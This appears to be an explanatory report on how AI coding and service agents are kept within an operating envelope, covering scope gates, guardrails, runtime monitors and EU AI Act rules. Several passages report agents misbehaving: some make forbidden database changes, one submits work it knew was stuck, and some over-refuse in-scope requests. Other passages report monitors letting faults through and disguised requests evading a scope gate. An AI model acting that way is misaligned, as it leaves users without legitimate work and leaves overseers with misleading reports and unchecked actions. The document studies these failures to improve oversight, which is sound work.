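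Suppose the tests did run. A model then labels the request as a bug fix, which the envelope allows, but finds that it doesn't state the desired behaviour. The fallback is to ask the developer what should happen at login. If the developer answers, the gate checks the request again with the answer included. Otherwise, the request stays outside the envelope and waits for a person.

Detecting conditions is much harder for a car, which has to recognise faded lane markings or sleet. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general models that read both images and text could recognise such conditions without special training. The best results came from splitting the job among five specialised prompts, each with definitions of the conditions it covered. An agent's developers could try the same approach, with a separate prompt for each condition that needs judgement.

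### The price of a wrong decision

In the worked example, 75 of every 100 requests fall inside the envelope and the agent solves 74.4% of them. It solves 40% of the 25 outside. Suppose a gate stops 80% of the outside requests and wrongly stops 5% of the inside ones. It turns away 20 + 3.75 = 23.75 requests and accepts 76.25, of which the agent solves

71.25 × 74.4% + 5 × 40% = 55.0

Success among accepted requests is therefore 55.0 / 76.25 = 72.1%, up from 65.8% without a gate, but the agent solves 55.0 tasks instead of 65.8. Other error rates give other bargains:

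| Outside requests stopped | Inside requests wrongly stopped | Turned away | Solved | Failed | Success among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (no gate) | 0% | 0 | 65.8 | 34.2 | 65.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 13.25 | 60.2 | 26.5 | 69.4% |
| 80% | 5% | 23.75 | 55.0 | 21.2 | 72.1% |
| 95% | 20% | 38.75 | 45.1 | 16.1 | 73.7% |
| 100% (perfect gate) | 0% | 25 | 55.8 | 19.2 | 74.4% |

The 80% gate prevents 13.0 failures and gives up 10.8 solved tasks. If a turned-away request counts as neither good nor harmful, the gate is worthwhile when a failure does at least 0.83 times as much harm as a solved task does good. Tightening the gate to 95% prevents another 5.1 failures but gives up another 9.9 solved tasks, so it is worthwhile only if a failure does nearly twice as much harm as a solved task does good. An error in a customer database is that harmful, but a typo in a help page is not.

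The share of requests that fall outside the envelope matters too. If only 5 in 100 were outside, the 80% gate would catch 4 of them and wrongly stop 4.75 of the 95 inside. More than half the people it turned away would have a fair complaint, and they might well look for ways around the gate.

### Fixed rules

A rule such as "at most 300,000 lines" is almost never wrong about the thing it measures, but it catches only the departures from the envelope that somebody thought to measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives an example from driving. If half of all out-of-scope cases involve a car that has left Germany, and the car detects this 99% of the time, the location check catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope cases.

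That is well short of the 80% in the example but, unlike other methods, a fixed rule lets its makers justify the figure before release, using data and expert opinion, and add a second rule for the next most common departure.

### Scope classifiers

Conditions about the kind of work need something that can read. A scope classifier is a model that labels a request as inside or outside, and the cheapest version is the agent itself, with instructions to refuse anything outside its job. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this arrangement on 20 open-weight models. They gave each model the instructions for 21 narrow assistants, then sent it questions that belonged to the job and exam questions that didn't. These are some of the English results:

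| Model | Inside requests refused | Outside requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 26.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% |

Qwen-3 distinguishes requests inside the envelope from those outside it almost perfectly when the outside requests are as remote as a physics question sent to a medical scheduling assistant, and current models are presumably better. But a repository agent whose envelope allows only minor package upgrades must refuse major ones, and the two requests may differ by a single digit.

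### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also learn only from requests inside the envelope and flag any that look different. This is appealing because nobody has a complete collection of requests outside it. But this approach mixes up three questions: whether the request meets the envelope's conditions, whether it resembles earlier examples, and whether the agent will handle it correctly.

A request can be inside the envelope without resembling the test inputs, or outside it despite resembling them. A bug report written in Portuguese may be unlike anything in the tests and still meet every condition in the repository agent's envelope. A tidy English report about a popular web framework may look familiar but be outside the envelope because its repository has 400,000 lines, which is over the limit.

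In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches rather than by the unfamiliar inputs it detects. They tested an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its ordinary test pictures and on 80.4% after they brightened the pictures by one step. A detector that rejected every brightened picture and passed every ordinary one would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one, and let through the 6.3% of ordinary pictures that the classifier got wrong. Their standard seems right for a claim about success rates, but an envelope may also exclude work that the agent does well but nobody has authorised it to do.

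Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a detector of this kind for text. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a sparse autoencoder can translate the activity in each layer into a list of recognisable features. The detector records which features usually follow one another from layer to layer when the model processes in-scope text, then flags text with unusual sequences. In an early version that only looked up pairs of features, a threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope text also flagged 39% of in-scope text, averaged over 12 comparisons. In the worked example, a gate with those error rates would turn away 53 of every 100 requests and leave the agent with 34.5 solved tasks.

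Shaheen and Mendelson's main version scores how likely each transition is. It was competitive with a strong existing detector on three collections where inside and outside texts were similar in style. On a fourth, with 150 narrow kinds of request, its performance fell sharply with the smaller of two models. They think the detector can't tell many of these requests apart because they activate much the same features. Requests just outside an agent's envelope are likely to be similarly difficult.

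The detection rate is also hard to establish for any such method. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* points out that makers can measure false alarms because they have plenty of examples from inside the envelope, but they have no representative sample of everything outside it. In the worked example, a company could measure the 5% false alarm rate before release, but the 80% detection rate would hold only for the kinds of outside request it had collected.

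### One check for each question

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared a separate monitor for each of the three questions, using a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The envelope monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed ranges. The familiarity monitor checked properties such as brightness against the training pictures. The failure monitor looked for internal activity unlike that seen when the model was right. The table recalculates their results on 2,212 test pictures as shares of the model's wrong and right answers:

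| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy on accepted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 79.8% |
| Envelope | 23% | 20% | 80.4% |
| Familiarity | 20% | 19% | 80.1% |
| Failure | 20% | 8% | 81.9% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 82.3% |

The envelope monitor was barely more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. Rejecting a fifth of the pictures at random would have worked almost as well. The model evidently gave right answers for many positions outside its stated range, so the range was a poor predictor of its errors. The three monitors together caught about half the errors but rejected 41% of all pictures, a loss of availability that Dario and colleagues consider too high for safety-critical use.

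The familiarity monitor was useful on corrupted pictures. At medium blur, the model was wrong on 42% of the pictures. The monitor rejected all the pictures at that level, including the 58% that the model got right, which may be acceptable if such blur is rare.

Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that the internal representation needs its own check, because an image can look valid and produce a confident answer without activating the features that the answer should be based on. It is an open question whether an equivalent check would work for a coding agent's long runs.

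### Predicting success before the agent starts

A gate can try to predict failure directly instead of checking the envelope. As the GAIA results showed, an agent's own confidence is a weak guide even after it has finished. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google instead used a separate, smaller model to screen bugs before its repair agent started work. The model received the bug report, a description of the agent's abilities and five guidelines, such as whether the report pointed to a precise place in the code. Its output had to be "success" or "failure", and the gate accepted a bug if the model gave "success" a probability of at least 50%.

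The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs, and it fixed 47 of them at least once. The gate cut the list to 39 bugs and raised the success rate of a single attempt from 11.3% to 21.1%. It let through only 16.5% of the bugs that the agent never fixed, but by the paper's figures it also kept only about 17 of the 47 that the agent had fixed. With one attempt per bug, the expected number of fixes falls from about 20 to 8. That loss may be acceptable to Google, which wanted to stop wasting reviewers' time on bad patches.

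The reports that passed the gate averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those it rejected, and they named more pieces of code. A gate like this partly favors well-written reports, so it might reject many requests from developers who write like those in SWE-chat.

Google added a second check, in which a model judged the finished patch. At the strictest setting, 53% of first patches were correct, but only 12 of the 174 bugs still had a patch. The two checks worked better together than alone. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a model given the patch tends to accept it too easily, while one given only the bug report judges the report's quality.

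### Noticing what is missing

Turning a request away loses the task, while a good question can save it. The agent first has to notice that something is missing.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified so that important details were missing. They gave agents either the full or the shortened version, with a simulated user who knew the full one, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged agents to ask questions.

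| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask when needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked questions on almost every request and Qwen asked none, so neither was telling the two kinds of request apart. When the instructions required questions, Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success rate it had with full information. It usually explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, averaging four questions compared with Qwen's six.

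In the worked example, 60 of every 100 requests are inside the envelope but underspecified. If an agent asked about 82% of them, as Sonnet 4 did with strong encouragement, and always got a useful answer, overall success would rise from 65.8% to 76.6%. This assumes that missing details lower the success rate on these requests by 22 points. If the drop were 6 points, as Kim and colleagues measured, overall success would rise by about 3 points, and the agent would still interrupt users 49 times per 100 requests.

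Ambig-SWE removes details from the request, where a careful reader could notice they are missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes the gaps harder to see. People planted three to five "blockers", or pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, in each of its 300 coding and database tasks. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent can't resolve a blocker by guessing or looking up the answer, but it can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that target a blocker.

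They score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers that the agent resolves):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of blockers it resolves by asking. An agent that resolves 80% of blockers by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5%, with 54% precision and 61% recall. It solved 91% of those tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. On coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common coding patterns that they fill a gap with a plausible guess.

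Newer models have closed much of this gap. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3%, apparently for both kinds of task combined. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, because the leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 at 38%, compared with a combined 24% in the original results. A task also counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so these scores overstate how well an agent would do with only one attempt.

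The harness also matters. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, rewrote the instructions and added a custom tool for asking questions. With these changes, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 15%. Telling Codex that it must ask helped. Claude Code benefited more from instructions that stopped it from inferring answers from existing code.

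Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't measure how often such forceful instructions would make an agent ask needless questions about a complete request. Makers who adopt these instructions should also test agents on complete requests, as Ambig-SWE does.

### Requests that drift outside

A request can pass the gate and still leave the envelope after the agent starts work. To test how much an agent can detect at the start, Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the database. The model found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. A gate that reads only the first message would probably miss most such blockers, however good its model.

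The gate has to check each new message, and it has to run again when the agent opens an unexpected kind of file and before the agent changes anything important. The gate also needs the session history, because "now do the same on the other one" may refer to the live server, and the message alone doesn't show that.

Repeating a check increases the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly stops 5% of the runs that are inside the envelope and the errors are independent, ten checks stop about 40% of those runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At 0.5% per check, the total is about 5%. Fixed rules are accurate enough to run before every action, while a model's judgement is better used only for new messages and large changes. Limits on tool calls can cover some of what the gate misses.

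Stopping halfway is also more awkward than refusing at the start, because the agent may have changed only some of the files. The repository agent at least saves its branch, so a person can continue from that point. If a detail is missing, asking for it is usually the better fallback because the agent keeps its progress.

An agent may carry on even after it notices a problem. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, the model recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A harness could watch for such statements and start the fallback itself, but this would not help with agents that are confidently wrong, which is how the GPT models usually failed in the same tests.

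### Hostile inputs

These error rates are averages over requests from people who weren't trying to fool the gate. When Lei and colleagues disguised out-of-envelope requests as ordinary ones, the share that Qwen-3 accepted rose from 0.7% to 71%. An attacker can also keep trying. If a gate has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 11% chance of catching ten in a row. Makers should therefore assume that some hostile inputs will get through and not rely on a gate alone to protect anything they must not lose.

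## How limits on actions keep an agent within its envelope

A gate will sometimes misclassify what a request involves. The makers can also let the agent accept any request but restrict the actions it can take. If the agent that receives "Login is broken again, please fix" has no access to the live customer database, it can't delete customer records there, even if it badly misreads the message or an attacker wrote it. This kind of limit is easier to guarantee than a success rate because the makers don't have to predict what users will send, but it does much less to help the agent succeed.

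### One tool call under a rule

Some limits are permanent, such as when an agent lacks a password. Others depend on the circumstances, so software has to check each action before it happens. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing the rules for these checks. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions called predicates, and an enforcement, which takes effect if all the conditions hold.

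Their example is an agent that can make bank transfers. A user asks it to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son, but a new colleague is also called Bob. The user has a rule for transfers outside the family:

1. The model proposes a call to the transfer tool.
2. The harness holds the call, because a transfer is the rule's trigger.
3. A short program tests the rule's predicate, which is that the recipient is not a verified family member.
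4. If the predicate is false, the transfer goes ahead. If it is true, the harness asks the user to approve or cancel it.

A rule can ask the user, stop the run, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it broke so that the model can change its plan. Testing the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, in coding runs that averaged 25 seconds, so rules like this can run before every action.

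Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds and wrote one rule for each kind. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports "over 90%", which matches these counts if we leave out 58 programs from two categories, where the agent ran code but didn't write the fault that the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

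The researchers then tested an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without rules, it carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so we can infer little from this result about hazards that nobody anticipated.

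Rules written by a model had more gaps. OpenAI's o1 wrote its rules from a tenth of the risky coding examples, and they flagged 87% of the rest. Some of these rules protected only the files named in the examples. One of its rules for the robotic arm banned pouring altogether, which would stop the arm from watering a plant.

A predicate can also be too easy to get around. One that checks for the command "rm" will miss a program that deletes files another way. The repository agent's access token gives stronger protection, because the code-hosting service refuses a forbidden action however the agent attempts it.

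### How much of a policy fits in rules

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an agent's policy ordinary software can enforce without a model's judgement. They call these software checks symbolic guardrails. They took policies from τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench) and from CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had no such policy, so they had models write one.

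| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93. Before the airline agent cancels a ticket, for example, software can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. The other five need software that tracks the order of actions or where information goes.

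The remaining quarter of the requirements concern tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. The makers can make some of these enforceable by changing the requirement. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. Replacing "routine changes" with a limit of 100 lines involves the same trade-off.

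The 74% also applies only to agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks. Makers of a general agent would probably have to start with broad prohibitions, such as a ban on access to other customers' data.

The researchers then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. The full policy was in the agent's instructions both times.

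| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, no run could break these rules, because the software rejected every call that would have broken them. Success rose in all four comparisons, though only the last two increases were statistically significant. The researchers think this is probably because a rejected call returns an error message that names the broken requirement, and the agent then tries something else. The AgentSpec rule against pouring stopped the run instead, which may partly explain why success fell there. Nobody has tested the two kinds of enforcement side by side, but explaining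 a refusal to the agent takes almost no extra work.

### Checks before, at and during execution

A rule can use only the facts available when it runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper, divides facts into three groups by when they become available. Its main example is a care-home robot that a caregiver tells to visit three rooms, check on the residents, and bring water if they need it. The last column applies the same division to a coding agent.

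| Stage | Facts available | Care robot | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before execution | The instruction, the user's role and the policy | Whether this caregiver may send the robot to these rooms | Whether this developer may request changes to payment code |
| At execution | The state of the surroundings | A clinical procedure has closed Room 15 | The test suite doesn't run |
| During execution | The agent's actions and their effects | A resident steps into the robot's path | A command is about to overwrite a colleague's edit |

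The paper argues that no single check can cover all three. Two runs can have the same instruction and the same plan, but Room 15 is open in one and closed in the other. A check based only on the plan must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Two runs can also start in identical surroundings, with a collision later in only one. A check made once all the facts are in is too late, because the robot may already have entered a room without permission, which nobody can undo.

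The proposed solution is a separate layer for each stage, where each layer relies on what the previous one has established. Let *U*, *O* and *F* stand for the first, second and third layers' guarantees holding. The chance that all three hold in a run is

P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* given *U*) × P(*F* given *U* and *O*)

If each of these probabilities is 0.99, the result is 0.99³, or about 0.970. The layers don't have to be independent, because each later probability already takes the earlier layers into account. With a 3% chance of failure per run, the chance that 20 independent runs are all safe is about 55%.

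The makers may know only how often each layer's guarantee holds overall, without the conditional figures. They can then use a lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2

With 0.99 for each layer, this gives 0.97, almost the same. The difference grows when the layers are weaker. In the paper's illustration, the overall probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a bound of 0.77. The conditional probabilities are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, and their product is 0.857. The last two conditional probabilities are higher than the overall ones because the first layer is assumed to remove some plans that would have caused trouble later.

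These inputs are hard to measure. The paper concedes that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, which breaks the usual statistical assumptions, and that one model used in several layers may fail in all of them at once. Multiplying also gives a looser limit than necessary if the makers can test the whole system. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent runs without a failure in any layer put the overall failure rate below about 1%. Treating the same result as three separate 1% limits, and multiplying the 99% success rates, only puts it below about 3%. The formula is more useful when different teams have to test the layers separately.

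### Whether three layers are necessary

The paper makes the stronger claim that every adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. Its proof assumes that actions in the physical world are generally irreversible. That is reasonable for a robot, but much of a coding agent's work is easy to undo. Because the repository agent works on its own branch, one check just before the merge could use the request, the state of the repository and the complete record of the agent's actions.

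Some software actions need an earlier check. Nobody can unsend an email, and a secret stays exposed once the agent has posted it publicly. The number of stages therefore depends on which irreversible actions the agent can take.

The makers can also set a limit for the worst case, so that it holds in any surroundings. For example, withholding the live database password from the repository agent protects the database at all three stages, and the agent can still fix bugs. The paper rejects worst-case limits on the grounds that they would block almost all useful work, but that objection doesn't apply to this agent.

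The proof is also weak because its claim is partly true by definition. A single component that made the right check at each of the three times would count as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries under the paper's definition, so a counterexample would be treated as confirmation. Two more modest points still hold and are useful. No check can use a fact that doesn't exist yet, and checks that leave separate records are easier to audit.

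### Runtime Assurance Contracts

Once several checks have run, something has to turn their results into a decision. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which specifies how an agent's authority changes as evidence comes in. The agent may act only if every mandatory check passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. There are six basic checks:

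- the action is within the agent's authority, or a reviewer has approved it
- the information behind it is current and traceable
- the record of the run is complete
- the component doing the work is qualified for it
- any required reviewer is qualified and can respond in time
- no earlier failure remains unresolved

Suppose an agent is preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The second check fails, so the agent has to refresh the list. The order then needs a clinician's approval. If no qualified clinician can respond before the deadline, the order waits or the run stops, and it never goes through by default. (An approval also lapses if the details that the clinician reviewed have changed.)

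An alternative is to add up weighted risk signals and block the action if the total is too high. Zabolotnii took an example from a vendor's documentation with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, which no single signal can reach. A coding agent could therefore be allowed to write a password into a file even when the secrets detector gives its maximum score, if no other signal is raised.

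In a test with 63 faults that the system should have blocked, the weighted score let 56 through and the contract let none through. But Zabolotnii proves that when signals are either on or off, the score matches the contract on every case if the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight, here 0.25. Any one signal is then enough to block the action, as it is under the contract. The contract's advantage is that nobody can choose bad weights.

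Another 24 faults in the test needed a person's review. The contract at first let seven of them through, then none after Zabolotnii used the same cases to improve its detectors. An OpenAI model then wrote 79 new faults without seeing the detectors, and the contract let 35 through. Some of those were flaws in the test or lay outside what the detectors were meant to find. Of the 62 that remained, 16 (26%) got through, including passwords inside database addresses and settings that quietly switched off tests. The best version of the weighted score missed the same cases because it used the same detectors.

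In another simulation, with 72 attempted actions in a code-merging workflow, the contract's decisions matched those of two model judges every time, as did those of a conventional system with the same capabilities. These results are a reason to work on the detectors, but they don't show that this form of contract works better than other careful designs.

### When a model checks the actions

Some checks need a model because the policy calls for judgement. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested model-based gates on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are fairly old models, and completed 2,160 episodes, each a full conversation with one customer. When an episode called for no change to the database, agents without gates changed it anyway 19.3% of the time in the airline tasks and 0.8% of the time in the retail tasks.

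Im then had a model check each change before it happened. In the strictest version, the harness blocked the change and ended the episode if the agent couldn't satisfy the checker after two corrections. None of the versions significantly reduced the forbidden changes.

Judging by the logs, one reason may be that the checker saw only the first 800 characters of each message in the history. In one retail episode, the order's status came at character 950, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status. A check can't be reliable without the relevant facts, and a symbolic guardrail could have read the status straight from the database. The two sets of experiments used different models, so we can't compare their results directly.

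A model's verdict was also an unreliable guide to whether the agent had behaved correctly. Companies rarely have an answer key for real conversations, so many have a model judge the transcripts. When Im's judge model scored an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 92% of the episodes that the benchmark failed.

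Two people labelled a sample of 120 episodes and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. These are the results of different ways of finding them:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed, out of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| A simple program | 0 | 2 |

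The program compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change happened. It has an unfair advantage because the benchmark supplies the first fact. A live service would have to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and for many requests that depends on details. Where the makers can specify it, the comparison takes little compute and is worth adding. A company that relied on the weaker judges alone could easily and wrongly conclude that its action limits were working.

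### How narrowly companies confined agents in 2025

Companies were already using tight limits before most of this research appeared. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among 60 deployed systems whose builders answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow people had laid out in advance.

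The teams used several methods to limit the damage a mistake could do. One agent could read a company's live systems and write bug reports but couldn't change anything. Other agents made their changes in an isolated environment, where rule-based checks had to pass before the work went further. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

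The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the "deployed" systems include pilots. The figures are also over a year old, and step limits may well have loosened as models improved. The newer GitHub agent described earlier can take on a whole task alone, but its access is still tightly restricted. Access restrictions may outlast step limits, because a more capable agent can use extra steps productively but still doesn't need most passwords.

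### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An agent can obey every limit and still fail the task. With symbolic guardrails on, GPT-5 broke none of the enforceable rules in τ²-bench but failed 30% of the tasks. Im's simple program also misses this kind of failure. People judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong in 53 of the 120 labelled episodes, and the program missed 29 of these. In 25 of the 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

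The login request could go wrong in the same way. The agent might repair the half-retired login system instead of the current one, even though it used only allowed tools, worked on its own branch and opened a pull request that followed the rules. No rule about actions would block this mistake, because the same edits would be right if the developer had meant that system.

In the worked example, the agent fails on 34 of every 100 real requests. Action limits may leave nearly all those failures in place, but many of them will now lead to ten minutes of work for a reviewer instead of the loss of the company's customer database. The benchmark score is still about 24 points too high for these users. It also may not apply to the restricted agent, since adding rules in the experiments above changed the success rate by between -4 and +13 points. The makers therefore have to measure the success rate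 again with the limits on.

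## How envelopes are published and when they stop being valid

An agent's success rate can change when its developers add a limit, switch to a new model, connect a tool or sell to a different kind of customer. A published envelope therefore has to list the version tested and the changes that would make the results out of date. Developers publish some of this now. The EU will require much more of it from December 2027 for certain uses, though probably not for fixing bugs.

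### What developers publish

The information exists, but it is scattered. These are the conditions attached to results in three developer documents from 2026:

| Document | Conditions given | Questions left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's application card for its coding agent | One repository, one branch, a temporary environment behind a firewall; tests on public code and synthetic scenarios | Which languages are too "obscure", and how well the agent does on private code |
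| OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the simulated coding runs) | 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and how often the model showed signs of recognising a test | How often the agent misbehaves for outside customers |
| OpenAI's *Research acceleration* | Separate success rates for each kind of research task, with agents working alone | Whether the rates hold outside OpenAI |

A company choosing a coding agent needs all of this about one product. GitHub's card comes closest to an envelope because it lists limits that software enforces. OpenAI is more specific about where its evidence came from, but the Astra figures are about misbehaviour, so a customer can't use them to learn how often the agent would fix a bug.

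### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. As National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, these are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The developer of such a system (the "provider") has to give instructions to the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The European Commission's *Article 13* page has the current text, which requires the instructions to include:

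- the intended purpose
- the accuracy found in testing, how the provider measured it, and the accuracy that deployers can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in proper use and in foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data
- any later changes that the provider had already planned when it assessed the system

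The intended purpose is close to an operating envelope, since its definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes "the specific context and conditions of use". It depends on the provider's sales materials as well as the technical documents, so advertising help with any task can widen the purpose.

The instructions for a hypothetical system that ranks job applicants might report 90% agreement with experienced recruiters on typed CVs and 75% on scanned ones. A retailer that receives equal numbers of each can expect 82.5%. Article 13 does not explicitly require providers to state the mix of inputs behind the expected accuracy, so the retailer can calculate this figure only if the provider publishes the two results separately.

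None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards.

### How the duties apply to general agents

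The European Commission doesn't treat agents as a separate category, so the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The repository agent described earlier would probably not count as high-risk. A general office agent is harder to classify because its users can ask it to fix a spreadsheet or to rank job applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that several agents feeding one decision count as a single system. The Commission's guidelines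 are a draft from May and would not bind courts, but they give providers a good reason to write a narrow envelope and make their marketing match it.

An agent can also reach a high-risk use without anyone choosing it. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to clear a backlog of email, and the agent ranks the job applications in it by how promising they look. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, argues that the current rules fit such cases badly because they depend on identifying a person or company that changed the system's purpose. General systems also usually lack an initial assessment that defines one purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a change with.

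### Which changes end an envelope

For high-risk systems, the Act's equivalent of expiry is a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the text from before the July amendments, requires a new assessment after such a change but exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn.

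Schnurr shows how hard it is to tell whether a modification is substantial, using a retailer that has bought a system for screening applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear when the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or when the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. A provider can avoid some of these disputes by assessing a wider range of conditions at the start, but that takes more evidence.

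A change can be legally routine and still make an old success rate wrong. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The vendor of the first system improves the scores under a plan it declared in advance. The alarm system relies on those scores, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The same can happen to a coding agent when one of its tools changes.

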